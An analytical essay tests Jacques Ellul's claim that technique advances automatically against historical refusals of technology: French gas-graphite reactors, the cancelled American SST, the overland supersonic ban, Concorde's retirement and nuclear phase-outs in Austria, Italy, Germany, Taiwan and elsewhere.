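- Deliberation: an identifiable body considered it and decided against it.
- Non-technical grounds: the decisive reason was something other than poor performance or high cost.
- Duration: the refusal lasted as long as the advantage did.
- No substitution: no other technique took over the same end.

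### Why each test is needed

Availability matters because Ellul wrote in 1954 that only a lack of means halts progress in certain countries. He would therefore expect a country to go without a machine it can neither build nor buy. A borderline case appears in his 1977 book. Peru had huge copper deposits at Cuajone that were very hard to extract, and in 1968 it asked the Soviet Union for help. Soviet experts reported that only the United States had the technology to mine the deposits properly. Peru could not do the work alone, but the technology was available because it could hire the Americans. If its government had left the copper in the ground out of hostility to American companies, that refusal would have passed the availability test.

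The advantage test prevents a defender of Ellul's theory from simply asserting that a refused method must have been less efficient in some other respect. Ellul relies on measured results, so it is fair to ask for the refuser's own measurements. If a ministry estimated a large gain and refused anyway, a defender who suspects a hidden inefficiency has to say what it was and show that the ministry knew of it. The test also excludes refusals of technology that would have brought little benefit, such as a landlocked country's decision not to buy icebreakers.

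A genuine counterexample requires an identifiable body that decided to refuse a technology, because Ellul can accept that a technique may go unused when nobody thinks of it. He also argues that technicians originate the decisions governments make. His example is Soviet planning, where experts first established what was possible and useful, and the plan followed. A historian therefore needs to know who advised what. The best evidence would be a parliament that rejected a technology its own engineers had recommended.

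In the test of non-technical grounds, "technical" has Ellul's broad sense, which includes cost accounting, so a reactor that costs too much has failed technically even if it runs perfectly. Religion, equality, national independence and the beauty of a valley are non-technical reasons. Safety is harder to classify. An airline that avoids an aircraft because a crash would bankrupt it is making a technical calculation, but a government that accepts a loss to spare other people a danger is acting on non-technical grounds. AI Impacts also looks for cases in which the decision-maker does not believe in the risk, as when ministers give way to public fears they consider unfounded, and these pass the test too. When motives are mixed, the test is whether the refuser would have gone ahead if efficiency had been the only consideration.

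Ellul did not deny that governments sometimes act on such reasons. He wrote that a political decision could halt technical progress, but that politics would inevitably lose the conflict and that the decision would be ruinous for politics. Under the duration test, this is a prediction, and it is wrong if a refusal lasts until the technology no longer offers an advantage. If the refusal collapses before then, it was a postponement and the prediction was right. Any verdict on a refusal still in force is provisional.

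Finally, the test of substitution is needed because Ellul expects technicians who meet an obstacle to reach the same result another way. He noted that solar energy had seemed uninteresting until oil became a problem. A country that replaces one machine with another has made an ordinary technical choice. Keeping an old craft alive alongside the factory is not a refusal either. Ellul observed that craft weaving came back as a luxury after industry had met the need for fabric, and he did not see this as a threat to technique.

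### The French reactors of 1969

France deliberately abandoned its natural-uranium reactors, and the decision is well documented, but it is not a genuine counterexample. The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) had chosen a design that used graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide gas to carry off the heat. Bercegol explains in *The technological priorities of French nuclear power* that this design suited a country with very little enriched uranium, which contains more of the isotope that splits readily. The reactors also produced plutonium, which France wanted for nuclear weapons.

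The state electricity company, EDF, cared more about cheap power. *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* (Works in Progress, 2025) reports that in 1965 the American company Westinghouse began to promote its pressurized-water reactor, which uses enriched uranium and ordinary water, around the world. EDF and the CEA spent two years studying American designs together, and EDF concluded that they would be 20 to 30 per cent cheaper even after paying for enrichment. (The article's newsletter edition gives about 20 per cent.) The CEA disputed the figures. EDF's workers, fearing for their jobs, went on strike in 1969 to defend the French design. President Charles de Gaulle also wanted a French reactor, and the switch to an American design became possible only when Georges Pompidou succeeded him that year.

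EDF then announced that it was giving up the design. According to ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, the announcement came just before five fuel elements melted in a gas-graphite reactor at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux on 17 October 1969, so the accident was not the reason. Construction of two pressurized-water reactors began at Fessenheim in 1970, and the government formally ended the gas-graphite programme in 1972.

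The case easily passes on availability, since French engineers had already built such reactors and France mined its own uranium. It also passes on deliberation, because EDF, the CEA and the cabinet all took part. It fails on advantage if EDF's estimate was right. But the CEA thought the estimate was wrong, and Bercegol notes that later research has questioned the economic case, so this failure is less certain than it seemed in 1969. France has never gone back to the design, but passing the duration test means little if the design had no advantage.

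A refusal most plainly fails as a counterexample when another technology replaces the one refused. France replaced one type of fission reactor with another. EDF ordered 16 pressurized-water reactors in 1974 alone, and the number of reactors in commercial operation in France rose from 15 to 55 during the 1980s. EDF's reasons were also technical in Ellul's sense, because it wanted cheaper electricity.

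The case is still not good evidence for Ellul. He listed the choice of reactor among the great technological errors that come from political imperatives, and he believed that trials had then proved that only enriched uranium was usable. But ASN describes EDF's reasons as economic rather than technical. Some of the French gas-graphite reactors kept producing electricity into the 1990s, so they were usable, though perhaps more expensive.

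Politics had also affected which reactor was cheaper. The pressurized-water type was developed from submarine engines, and Bercegol thinks it benefited from the great effort put into improving them. If the United States had not wanted nuclear submarines, EDF might have been comparing quite different prices. In *Political Designs*, Gabrielle Hecht treats two early French reactors as political, industrial and technological statements. According to Hunt's review of her book *The Radiance of France*, Hecht uses the term "technopolitics" for the way people make technical decisions in light of political considerations. If Hecht is right, politics had helped to shape both reactors, so Ellul cannot describe 1969 as a victory of technique over politics.

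In the late 1960s de Gaulle refused an American reactor that France could have licensed and that its own electricity company considered cheaper, because he wanted the country to be independent. This refusal is a better candidate. It meets the criteria of availability, advantage, deliberation and grounds, but fails on duration, since his successor gave way in 1969, and on substitution, since France was building gas-graphite reactors for the same purpose. Ellul's prediction that politics would lose came true here, though partly by chance, because de Gaulle had resigned after losing an unrelated referendum on regional government and the Senate.

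### What a refusal could refute

Even a refusal that passed all six tests would count against only some of Ellul's claims. Automatism is the easiest to refute, since one such refusal would show somebody making a choice that Ellul thought impossible. This would be true whether the technology was already in use or still being planned.

Testing irreversibility requires a different kind of case, in which people permanently give up a technique already in use, because a country that never had a technology has nothing to reverse. Such a case would not refute the law, which covers only the ensemble of techniques, but it would undermine Ellul's argument from livelihoods. He thought that nobody could overthrow a technology unless the people who lived by it agreed and public opinion changed.

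The French strike is weak evidence against this. The change went ahead without the agreement of EDF's workers, but France kept its existing reactors, and the new ones also needed staff. A phase-out that closed working plants without replacing them with anything similar would be much harder for Ellul to explain.

By Ellul's own standard, closing an industry is a true reversal even if the knowledge survives in books and archives. He wrote that what counts for technique, unlike science, is its spread through large-scale use, not the invention or its application in the laboratory. A defender of his theory therefore can't dismiss a country's closure of its plants on the grounds that it kept the blueprints.

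No single refusal can refute the claim that the ensemble of techniques keeps growing. A counterexample would be a society that decided to stop adding to its methods in every field while it still had the money, people and ideas to continue. If it gave up nuclear reactors, for example, it could not move the engineers into computing or spend the savings on better management. Ellul considered something similar when he discussed the Meadows report of 1972, a study for the Club of Rome that recommended an end to growth in population and industry. He classed this as a voluntary curb and did not expect it to happen. Even zero industrial growth might not be a counterexample, since sharing out a fixed output fairly would probably require new planning methods, which are also technique.

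It would also be hard to tell whether the ensemble had stopped growing. Ellul admitted that nobody could list all the technical improvements made in a year, let alone weigh their importance against those of 1920. He used this point against writers who claimed to have proved that progress was accelerating, but it also weakens his own position, because nobody can show that growth never stops without a way to measure it. Evidence that growth had stopped would have to be indirect, such as a deliberate cut in research across most fields that lasted for decades and did not lead to a rush of imported methods.

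### Slowing down without refusing

A slowdown in technical progress would not be enough to count as a counterexample, because inventors might be running out of ideas. Ellul quotes a law from an author named Wolf, who held that past progress limits future progress and leaves only a small fraction still to be made. Ellul rejected this law because scientific knowledge keeps expanding. But if Wolf was right, progress could almost stop without anyone refusing a technology.

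Suppose there are 1,000 useful methods to discover and people adopt each one as soon as they find it. The stock of methods grows by 10 per cent a year at first, but the rate falls in proportion to the share already found, to 5 per cent when people have found 500 methods and 1 per cent when they have found 900. This is logistic growth, the usual mathematical model of growth towards a limit. It would refute Ellul's law of geometric progress but not automatism, because people still adopt every method they find.

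A slowdown in technical progress would support Ellul's theory if malfunctions in the technical system caused it. In 1977 he considered three ways technical growth might end (a voluntary curb, a sudden collapse and a gradual halt) and accepted none of them. He expected malfunctions to multiply until the resulting disorder slowed the whole system down.

A refusal and a shortage of ideas may produce the same curve of output or patents, so such statistics cannot distinguish them. One has to look for projects that competent people thought promising, that somebody could have paid for, and that a responsible body turned down. Such refusals may occur even while technique as a whole is speeding up, so faster progress does not rule them out.

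### Whether the tests are too strict

The tests are strict because they are meant to rule out any reply from Ellul, but a refusal can fail them and still matter a great deal. A decision that a later government reverses may have permanent effects. France eventually gave up its gas-graphite design, but Bercegol records that the early reactors at Marcoule were ready to supply plutonium for the first French nuclear test in 1960. Without them, France would have had to find another way to build the bomb or wait longer for it.

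The substitution test is too crude as a yes-or-no question. Some other technique can serve nearly every human purpose, particularly if technique includes timetables and training courses, so almost no refusal would pass. A better question is how much of the refused technology's advantage the substitute provides. If a refused machine would have saved a country 100 million euros a year and its replacement saves 90 million, the refusal costs 10 million a year and is fairly trivial. If the replacement saves only 20 million, the country is giving up 80 million a year for the sake of something else, and Ellul has to explain why.

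How long a refusal lasts also matters more for some of his claims than for others. A refusal that collapses after ten years supports his view that politics loses to technique in the end, but for those ten years people did what he said they could not do. He could answer that automatism takes time, since he allowed that a society may resist a new technique until one or the other has adjusted. That is plausible for a delay of a few years, but if he allowed several decades, automatism would rule out almost nothing a government might do.

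## The abandonment of supersonic airliners

Ellul cites the American supersonic airliner as a modern renunciation, but its cancellation only partly explains why passengers no longer fly faster than sound. Congress stopped funding the aircraft in 1971. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, and in 2003 British Airways and Air France retired Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner. The legislators, regulators and airlines had different reasons, so their decisions do not form one continuous refusal.

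### Noise and fuel

The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal to lift the ban, explains that an aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves along its whole length. On the way down they merge into two sudden jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, along a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure its strength in pounds per square foot (psf) of pressure above normal.

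The shock waves also take energy from the aircraft, which adds drag. A Boeing 747 in cruise had roughly one tonne of drag for every 17 tonnes of weight, while Concorde at twice the speed of sound had about one for every seven. Because work is drag multiplied by distance, Concorde's engines had to do about 2.4 times as much work to move the same weight the same distance. They turned fuel into thrust more efficiently at that speed, which made up part of the difference, but the slender cabin meant that the fuel was divided among only about 100 people.

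### Congress stops the American programme

President Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic transport, or SST, in June 1963. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan American had just taken options on six. According to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a case history of the project, officials seemed to realise that the aircraft was premature and might be uneconomic, but felt that international competition left them no choice. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Airlines nevertheless placed orders for 122 aircraft, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history.

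Kennedy wanted the aircraft to cost about as much to run as ordinary jets and to keep its boom below 1.5 psf in cruise. Boeing could not meet both goals. Its swing-wing design had won the contract, but the machinery proved too heavy. The FAA then had to choose between a less economical aircraft, a larger and louder one, and cancellation. It chose the larger one, which weighed more than twice Kennedy's limit and would have produced booms of 2 psf in cruise and 3.5 psf while accelerating. One official told the *New York Times* that they were "all-out for economics now" and no longer cared about the boom.

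The FAA already had evidence of how people would react. For five months in 1964 it exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot. Afterwards 73 per cent of the residents polled felt they could learn to live with the booms. In a city of 300,000, the remaining 27 per cent would be about 80,000 people. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster. The FAA still based many of its market forecasts on supersonic flight over land.

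In 1967 William Shurcliff, a Boston physicist, helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. He ran it mostly from home in the evenings, and it grew to about 4,000 members. Later opponents added that supersonic airliners' engines would be intolerably noisy near airports and that the exhaust might damage the ozone layer or alter the climate.

President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969. The government's own panels doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets and found that a very high percentage of people under its path would consider the booms intolerable. They also thought Concorde's prospects were poor, which removed much of the original reason for the race. A panel of outside technical experts recommended ending the programme. Nixon continued it anyway, saying he wanted the United States to lead the world in air transport.

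The reviewers advised stopping, and a president kept the project going for prestige. This is almost the reverse of Ellul's picture, in which technicians press ahead and politicians follow.

The Senate voted against further funds in December 1970, but a compromise extended funding until March. On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 218 to 204 against the aircraft, then 215 to 204 on a roll call, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported. Six days later the Senate refused by 51 to 46 to restore the money, despite the pressure from the administration, labor and industry that The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* described. Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51* records that on 12 May the House reversed itself, voting 201 to 195 to continue the programme. A week later the Senate struck out the revived funds by 58 to 37, as the New Zealand newspaper Press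 reported in *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). The government had spent nearly a billion dollars on the programme, and no American SST had flown.

If three senators had changed sides in March, the Senate would have backed the aircraft by 49 to 48. Under automatism, legislators merely record the result of a calculation, which is hard to reconcile with so close a vote. A defender of Ellul could reply that they were slow to accept what the experts had told Nixon in 1969, but that would mean the experts' calculation had not decided the matter by itself.

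The best evidence about motives comes from Bell's history thesis, *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (1974). He sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, especially those who had switched from support to opposition, and compared their answers with reports from the time. He concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental arguments would have been enough alone. Politicians' memories of their own motives are not very reliable, but his conclusion is plausible because the votes were close.

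### The ban on flying supersonically over land

The 1973 ban had the narrower purpose of protecting people on the ground from sonic booms. Researchers could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was not good enough to enforce one. The FAA therefore prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound without special authorisation. It explained that it did not object to speed itself, and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

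In 1978 the United States also forbade airliners flying to or from its airports to let their sonic booms reach the coast. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed, provided it slowed down in time. When the American airline Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, it had to keep them below the speed of sound, which removed most of the reason for using them.

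Congress had already ended the American SST before the ban, but the prospect of a ban had weakened the economic case for the aircraft, because it would have had to be profitable on ocean routes alone. Nixon's transportation secretary had promised as early as 1969 that it would not fly supersonically over the United States.

### Concorde's 27 years

Britain and France built 20 Concordes, including prototypes, and 14 carried paying passengers. British Airways and Air France began commercial flights in January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro via Dakar. They added Washington that year and New York in 1977. Most other routes did not last, and New York became the main route. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) puts the New York to London flight at just under three and a half hours, about half what it takes now.

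Passengers paid heavily for the time saved, with a return ticket between New York and London costing about 8,000 dollars in 1997. British Airways reported operating profits on Concorde from the 1980s, while Air France did less well. Those profits were possible only because taxpayers had paid for development and the airlines had bought the aircraft for much less than they cost to make. Pan American gave up its options in 1973, and no airline apart from the two national carriers bought a Concorde.

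In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed after take-off from Paris, killing 113 people. Flights resumed in November 2001, shortly after the attacks of 11 September had reduced demand for air travel. In April 2003 Air France and British Airways announced that they would retire the fleet, citing fewer passengers and rising maintenance costs. Airbus, which had inherited responsibility for supporting the aircraft, was no longer willing to do so on the old terms.

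Concorde's adoption, rather than its retirement, is awkward for Ellul's theory. Two governments chose an aircraft that used far more fuel per passenger than its rivals, largely for national prestige, and their airlines flew it for 27 years. If people automatically adopted the most efficient method, it would never have entered service. Ellul could call it a political error that technique eventually corrected, but such a long delay is hard to reconcile with an automatic process.

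### The return of supersonic flight

Engineers have since found two ways to deal with the boom. One, called Mach cutoff, is to fly high and only slightly faster than sound when the weather is suitable. Sound travels faster in the warmer air lower down, which bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, demonstrated this technique with its XB-1 test aircraft on 10 February 2025.

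The other way is to keep the shock waves from merging. NASA's X-59 has a nose almost 30 feet long and an engine on top of the fuselage so that people on the ground should hear a soft thump, according to R&D World's *How NASA designed the X-59 to eliminate the sonic boom*. It first flew in October 2025 and exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026. *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it reached its target speed and altitude a week later. The first supersonic flight did not show whether the design was quiet, because booms from an accompanying fighter drowned out any sound the X-59 made, as NASA (2026) acknowledged. NASA plans to fly it over several American communities and ask residents what they think of the noise.

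The law is also changing, though more slowly than President Trump wanted. In June 2025 he ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives the deadline as 3 December 2025, but the FAA did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The proposal would let operators fly faster than sound over land if they could show that the pressure on the ground would not exceed 0.11 psf, about a twelfth of the average boom in Oklahoma City. Public comments closed on 17 August 2026, and the ban remains until a final rule replaces it.

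Even then, airlines could not start selling tickets. The FAA has yet to set take-off and landing noise standards for the new aircraft, and it does not expect manufacturers to apply for certification based on this proposal alone. It has promised a further proposal later in 2026. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises government documents, the president's order allowed 18 months to propose the certification standards, until early December 2026. The final standards are due in June 2027. Congress is considering a separate bill, which was awaiting action in the Senate in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

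Boom's planned airliner, Overture, is meant to carry 60 to 80 passengers at 1.7 times the speed of sound. New Atlas reports that the company has 130 orders and pre-orders and that it ran the core of its own engine for the first time on 21 November 2026. Boom decided to build an engine after Rolls-Royce pulled out and other manufacturers declined to take part. It hopes to pay for the airliner by selling the same core in gas turbines for data centres, but its first turbine customer, with an order worth 1.25 billion dollars, withdrew in September. Boom had aimed to have Overture ready in 2029 but now admits it may be a year or two late.

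### How the three decisions fare on the six tests

| Test | Congress cancels the SST, 1971 | FAA bans overland flight, 1973 | Airlines retire Concorde, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
| Advantage | Fails, on the 1969 reviews | Passes on time, uncertain on money | Fails, on the airlines' figures |
| Deliberation | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Non-technical grounds | Mixed | Passes | Fails |
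| Duration | No American SST since | In force, under review | No return to service |
| No substitution | Partly passes | Partly passes | Partly passes |

Subsonic jets could carry passengers on the same routes but more slowly, so each decision only partly passes the substitution test. Concorde's passengers could still fly to New York, but the flight took about three and a half hours longer.

The reasons for the cancellation are harder to classify than Bell's findings suggest. If he is right, Congress would have continued the programme if there had been no environmental objections, so the objections appear decisive. But Congress would have continued it for the sake of jobs and prestige. If efficiency had been the only consideration, the 1969 reviews would probably have ended the programme two years earlier. The cancellation is therefore evidence of a real choice, but not of people giving up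 a more efficient method.

The retirement of Concorde is the weakest candidate for a deliberate refusal of technology. The airlines stopped flying it when they expected it to lose money, as automatism predicts.

The overland ban is a much stronger example of deliberate refusal. The aircraft existed, and flying across the country faster would have saved travellers hours, but the regulator gave up that saving to spare other people the noise. The example is weakest on whether supersonic travel offered an overall advantage, because nobody has shown that the time saved was worth the extra fuel and higher fares. Even the FAA's summary of the proposed repeal quantifies only the savings from processing flight authorisations, about 2.4 million dollars.

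If Americans refused supersonic flight itself, they have only postponed it, and the wording of the 1973 rule makes the ban resemble a moratorium that ends when engineers solve the problem. But if they refused to live under sonic booms, that refusal is still in force and the new rule would preserve it. Mach cutoff works only a little above the speed of sound, so Overture could not use its full speed over land under the proposed limit. Ellul would recognise the pattern of a technical problem leading to a technical solution, but here public objections to noise defined the problem, and the engineers had to work within them.

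The ban cannot explain the whole gap, because it never stopped airlines from flying supersonically across the oceans, and no company built a successor to Concorde even for those routes. Losing the overland routes did make a successor harder to pay for, because development costs would be spread over fewer sales. If a new airliner cost 10 billion dollars to develop, this would add 100 million to the cost of each aircraft if 100 were sold, but only 20 million if 500 were sold. But Concorde could not recover its development costs even on the busiest ocean route, and doubts about the American SST began with forecasts made before the ban. Poor economics is therefore the main reason for the fifty years without a successor, and the refusal to tolerate booms made the economics worse. The absence of supersonic airliners will have been a postponement if Overture enters service and covers its costs.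 If it flies but loses money, as Concorde did when development costs are included, the case for poor economics will be much stronger.

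## National decisions to give up nuclear power

The airlines that retired Concorde expected to lose money on it. Several countries, however, have given up nuclear reactors that were working well, and Austria gave up one that was finished but never started. Most of the cost of nuclear power goes into building the plant, so these countries had already spent most of the money, which makes their decisions harder to explain as attempts to save it.

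### From one unused reactor to a whole fleet

By 1978 Austria's federal and provincial electricity companies had built a 692-megawatt reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna, and the fuel was on site. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted to start it but put the question to a referendum on 5 November that year. Of 3.2 million valid votes, 50.5 per cent were against, a majority of about 29,500. In December parliament banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity, and in 1999 it added a ban to the constitution.

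Opponents feared earthquakes and radiation, and pointed out that Austria had nowhere to put the waste. Kreisky had also hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who had nothing against reactors a reason to vote no. Some voters were therefore judging Kreisky, but few can have been judging the plant's efficiency.

In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted on whether to abolish three legal provisions: the government's power to choose a site for a nuclear plant when the local authorities would not, payments to municipalities that accepted a plant, and the state electricity company's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Between 72 and 81 per cent voted to abolish each one. None of the questions asked directly whether to close existing plants, but governments took the results as a verdict on nuclear power, and by 1990 they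 had closed the last three plants, which had a total capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. They also replaced two unfinished reactors at Montalto di Castro with a plant burning oil and gas. When a later government planned to return to nuclear power, 94 per cent of voters rejected the idea in a 2011 referendum, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan.

Germany had 17 reactors at the start of 2011, with a capacity of about 20 gigawatts. They had supplied over a fifth of its electricity the year before. A law of 2002 already limited their operating lives, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended them by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident, her government reversed this decision and shut the oldest plants at once. On 30 June 2011 the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022. About 11.4 gigawatts remained in 2017, the reference year of *Effects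 of a Coal Phase-Out on Market Dynamics* (2019), a simulation of the German electricity market. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off most of its gas deliveries to Germany.

The German government had asked two commissions for advice. The reactor safety commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. An ethics commission, which included clergy and social scientists, recommended closing the plants within a decade because the country had less risky ways of producing electricity. Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her view of the remaining risk. The decision to close the plants did not depend on any new finding that they were faulty or expensive.

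Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). Its rival, the Kuomintang, built the island's six reactors, with a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts. After Fukushima, protests grew so strong that a Kuomintang government halted work on a fourth plant in 2014, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026). The Democratic Progressives took office in 2016 and wrote a nuclear phase-out into the Electricity Act.

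In 2018 Taiwanese voters repealed that provision. A few weeks later the economics minister announced that no plant would be extended or restarted, citing "strong public objection". The government, which opposed nuclear power, let each operating licence expire after 40 years despite the vote, and the last reactor, at Maanshan, shut down on 17 May 2025. In Austria, by contrast, voters had overruled a government that wanted nuclear power.

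### Closing a reactor and declining to build one

An existing nuclear reactor is cheap to run. Suppose a 1-gigawatt reactor costs 10 billion euros to build, operates 90 per cent of the time and has running costs of 30 euros per megawatt-hour. It produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. Paying off the construction cost over 40 years at 7 per cent interest takes 750 million euros a year, or 95 euros per megawatt-hour, which brings the full cost of electricity from a new reactor to 125 euros per megawatt-hour. Closing the reactor once it is built saves only the 30 euros in running costs, because the construction money has already been spent. If the market price is 80 euros, the purely economic case against closing an existing reactor is about as strong as the case against building a new one.

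The assumed construction cost is realistic for western Europe. In France, EDF expected its 1.6-gigawatt reactor at Flamanville to cost 3.3 billion euros and to start in 2012. It first supplied the grid in December 2024 and cost about 13 billion in 2015 prices, or 8 billion per gigawatt. In the same year's prices, the estimate for the two British reactors at Hinkley Point rose from 18 billion pounds in 2016 to between 31 and 35 billion in 2024. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 was about 14 years late when it began regular production the day after Germany closed its last reactors.

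Forecasts for new projects differ so much that they are of little use. *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again* (Michel, 2026) quotes an energy expert who puts the cost at 5 to 8 billion Swiss francs per gigawatt, including operation and dismantling, which looks optimistic compared with Flamanville. Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026) mentions calculations of about 40 billion euros for three small reactors at Ringhals in Sweden, with a combined capacity of just over 1.4 gigawatts, but notes that nobody yet knows the price. That is about 28 billion euros per gigawatt, so the figure probably includes financing or further reactors.

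Countries that decline to build reactors are poor evidence against automatism, since many would have declined on cost alone. Closing reactors that are safe to run is much better evidence. Zwentendorf never produced any electricity, but in economic terms it belongs with the closures because Austria had already paid for it.

### What the German phase-out cost

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) gives the most careful estimate of the cost of closing working nuclear plants. It covers the closures that followed Fukushima, which removed more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity. The economists used hourly data on power plants and machine learning to estimate how much each source would have produced if the reactors had kept running. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because demand, fuel prices and the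 supply of wind and solar power were also changing. They found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost output.

Jarvis and colleagues estimate that Germany's nuclear phase-out costs society 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly through deaths from the air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel. The figure of 1,100 additional deaths a year that newspapers often quote comes from a 2019 working paper, which gave a higher total cost of about 12 billion dollars a year. The economists conclude that politicians would have had to greatly overestimate the danger or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

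Defenders of the phase-out answer, correctly, that Germany's renewable output rose by more than its nuclear output fell between 2010 and 2023. Coal output also dropped by about half over that period. But the study estimates what would have happened if the reactors had kept running, so these figures do not refute it. If the wind and solar farms would have been built anyway, they could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power. The defenders' reply works only to the extent that the phase-out itself led to more renewables. It may have led to some, but Germany had been subsidising them generously since 2000.

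A stronger objection is that an average from the early years should not be projected into the future. As coal disappears from the German grid, the power that replaces a lost reactor becomes cleaner and causes fewer deaths. The climate harm is also partly uncertain, because European power stations share a limit on carbon emissions, so extra emissions in Germany may force cuts elsewhere. Cuts elsewhere would not protect people who breathe soot from German coal plants. Germany also chose to close its reactors before its coal plants. The government's coal commission proposed 2038 as the final date for coal, 15 years after the last reactor closed.

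The study appeared 11 years after the Bundestag's decision, so the government had no estimate of the deaths, but it had clearly believed that the reactors were worth keeping on economic grounds. Less than a year before Fukushima, it had extended their lives, presenting them as a cheap, low-carbon bridge to renewable energy. It then closed them because it was no longer willing to accept a small chance of a catastrophe. Ellul could call the avoidance of accidents a kind of efficiency, but the government's own safety experts had not found that an accident had become more likely.

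### Countries that have changed their minds

Since the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several countries have begun to reverse their phase-outs. Belgium passed a law in January 2003 to close all seven of its reactors. After the invasion, the government negotiated with their owner, the French company Engie, to keep the two newest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. In May 2025 parliament voted by a large majority to repeal the phase-out law and its ban on new plants. But two more reactors closed later that year, bringing the total to five (World Nuclear News, *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended*, 2026).

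The Belgian state now wants to buy all seven reactors. It and Engie have given themselves until 12 December 2026 to agree on the outline of a deal, but they still disagree about the price. The purchase may bring back less capacity than it suggests, because only two or perhaps three of the reactors may be able to run for longer, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal*. Existing reactors are very valuable at current electricity prices, which averaged 174 euros per megawatt-hour on the market in October, while the two surviving reactors have a guaranteed price of just over 90 euros.

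Taiwan has taken political steps back towards nuclear power but has not yet restarted a reactor. The legislature extended the permitted operating life of reactors from 40 to 60 years just days before the last one closed. In August 2025, 74 per cent of voters supported restarting Maanshan, but Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung seeks full safeguards before Maanshan nuclear plant restart* (2026) explains that the 4.3 million votes in favour fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. On 28 November 2026, a broader proposal to abandon the nuclear-free policy passed that threshold with 7.4 million votes in favour, about 62 per cent of the total, according to preliminary results. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) notes that the vote neither repeals existing law nor authorises a restart.

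Taiwan's governing party had changed its position on nuclear power before this vote. In March the state utility, Taipower, submitted a plan to restart Maanshan, and the regulator finished reviewing it in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). The economics minister expects the plant to reopen in 2028 at the earliest. Taipower has ruled out restarting the oldest plant, which closed in 2018 and 2019, because its equipment has aged too badly. A country that reverses its decision a few years after closing its plants may therefore be unable to reopen all of them.

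Italy, Switzerland and Sweden would have to build new reactors, which is harder. The Italian Senate gave final approval to an enabling law on nuclear power on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The government has 12 months from the law's entry into force to write the detailed rules, and the law does not authorise any plant (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026). Ministers hope to have the first small reactors around 2033 or 2034 (San Marino RTV, *Nucleare, via libera definitivo del Senato*). That is probably too early, given the delays at Flamanville and Olkiluoto and the fact that Italy has not run a reactor since the 1980s.

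Swiss voters approved a gradual phase-out of nuclear power in 2017, with 58 per cent in favour. The phase-out banned new plants but let existing ones continue, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants* reports that four reactors still supply about 30 per cent of the country's electricity. Parliament voted in 2026 to lift the ban. Opponents collected 131,793 signatures against the change, so voters will decide on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

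The Swiss vote may make little practical difference. Michel found that the utilities Axpo and Alpiq did not want to build under present conditions, and that no new plant was likely to operate before 2045. *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), by the campaign group Nein zu neuen AKW, quotes a manager at another utility, BKW, who called new reactors unrealistic and expected costs near the top of a range of 10 to 40 billion francs. The group has a clear reason to choose such quotations, but the companies that would have to invest agree with it. Switzerland gives up very little by banning plants that nobody is offering to build, so its refusal fails the test of advantage for now.

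A 1980 referendum led Sweden's parliament to plan an end to nuclear power by 2010, but parliament later dropped the deadline. Six of the country's 12 reactors closed between 1999 and 2020. newmoney's *Σουηδία*, a Greek report on the Swedish programme, attributes the closures to political pressure, which is true of the first two. The owners of the other four mainly blamed low electricity prices and a tax on nuclear capacity, so the motives for those closures were at least mixed.

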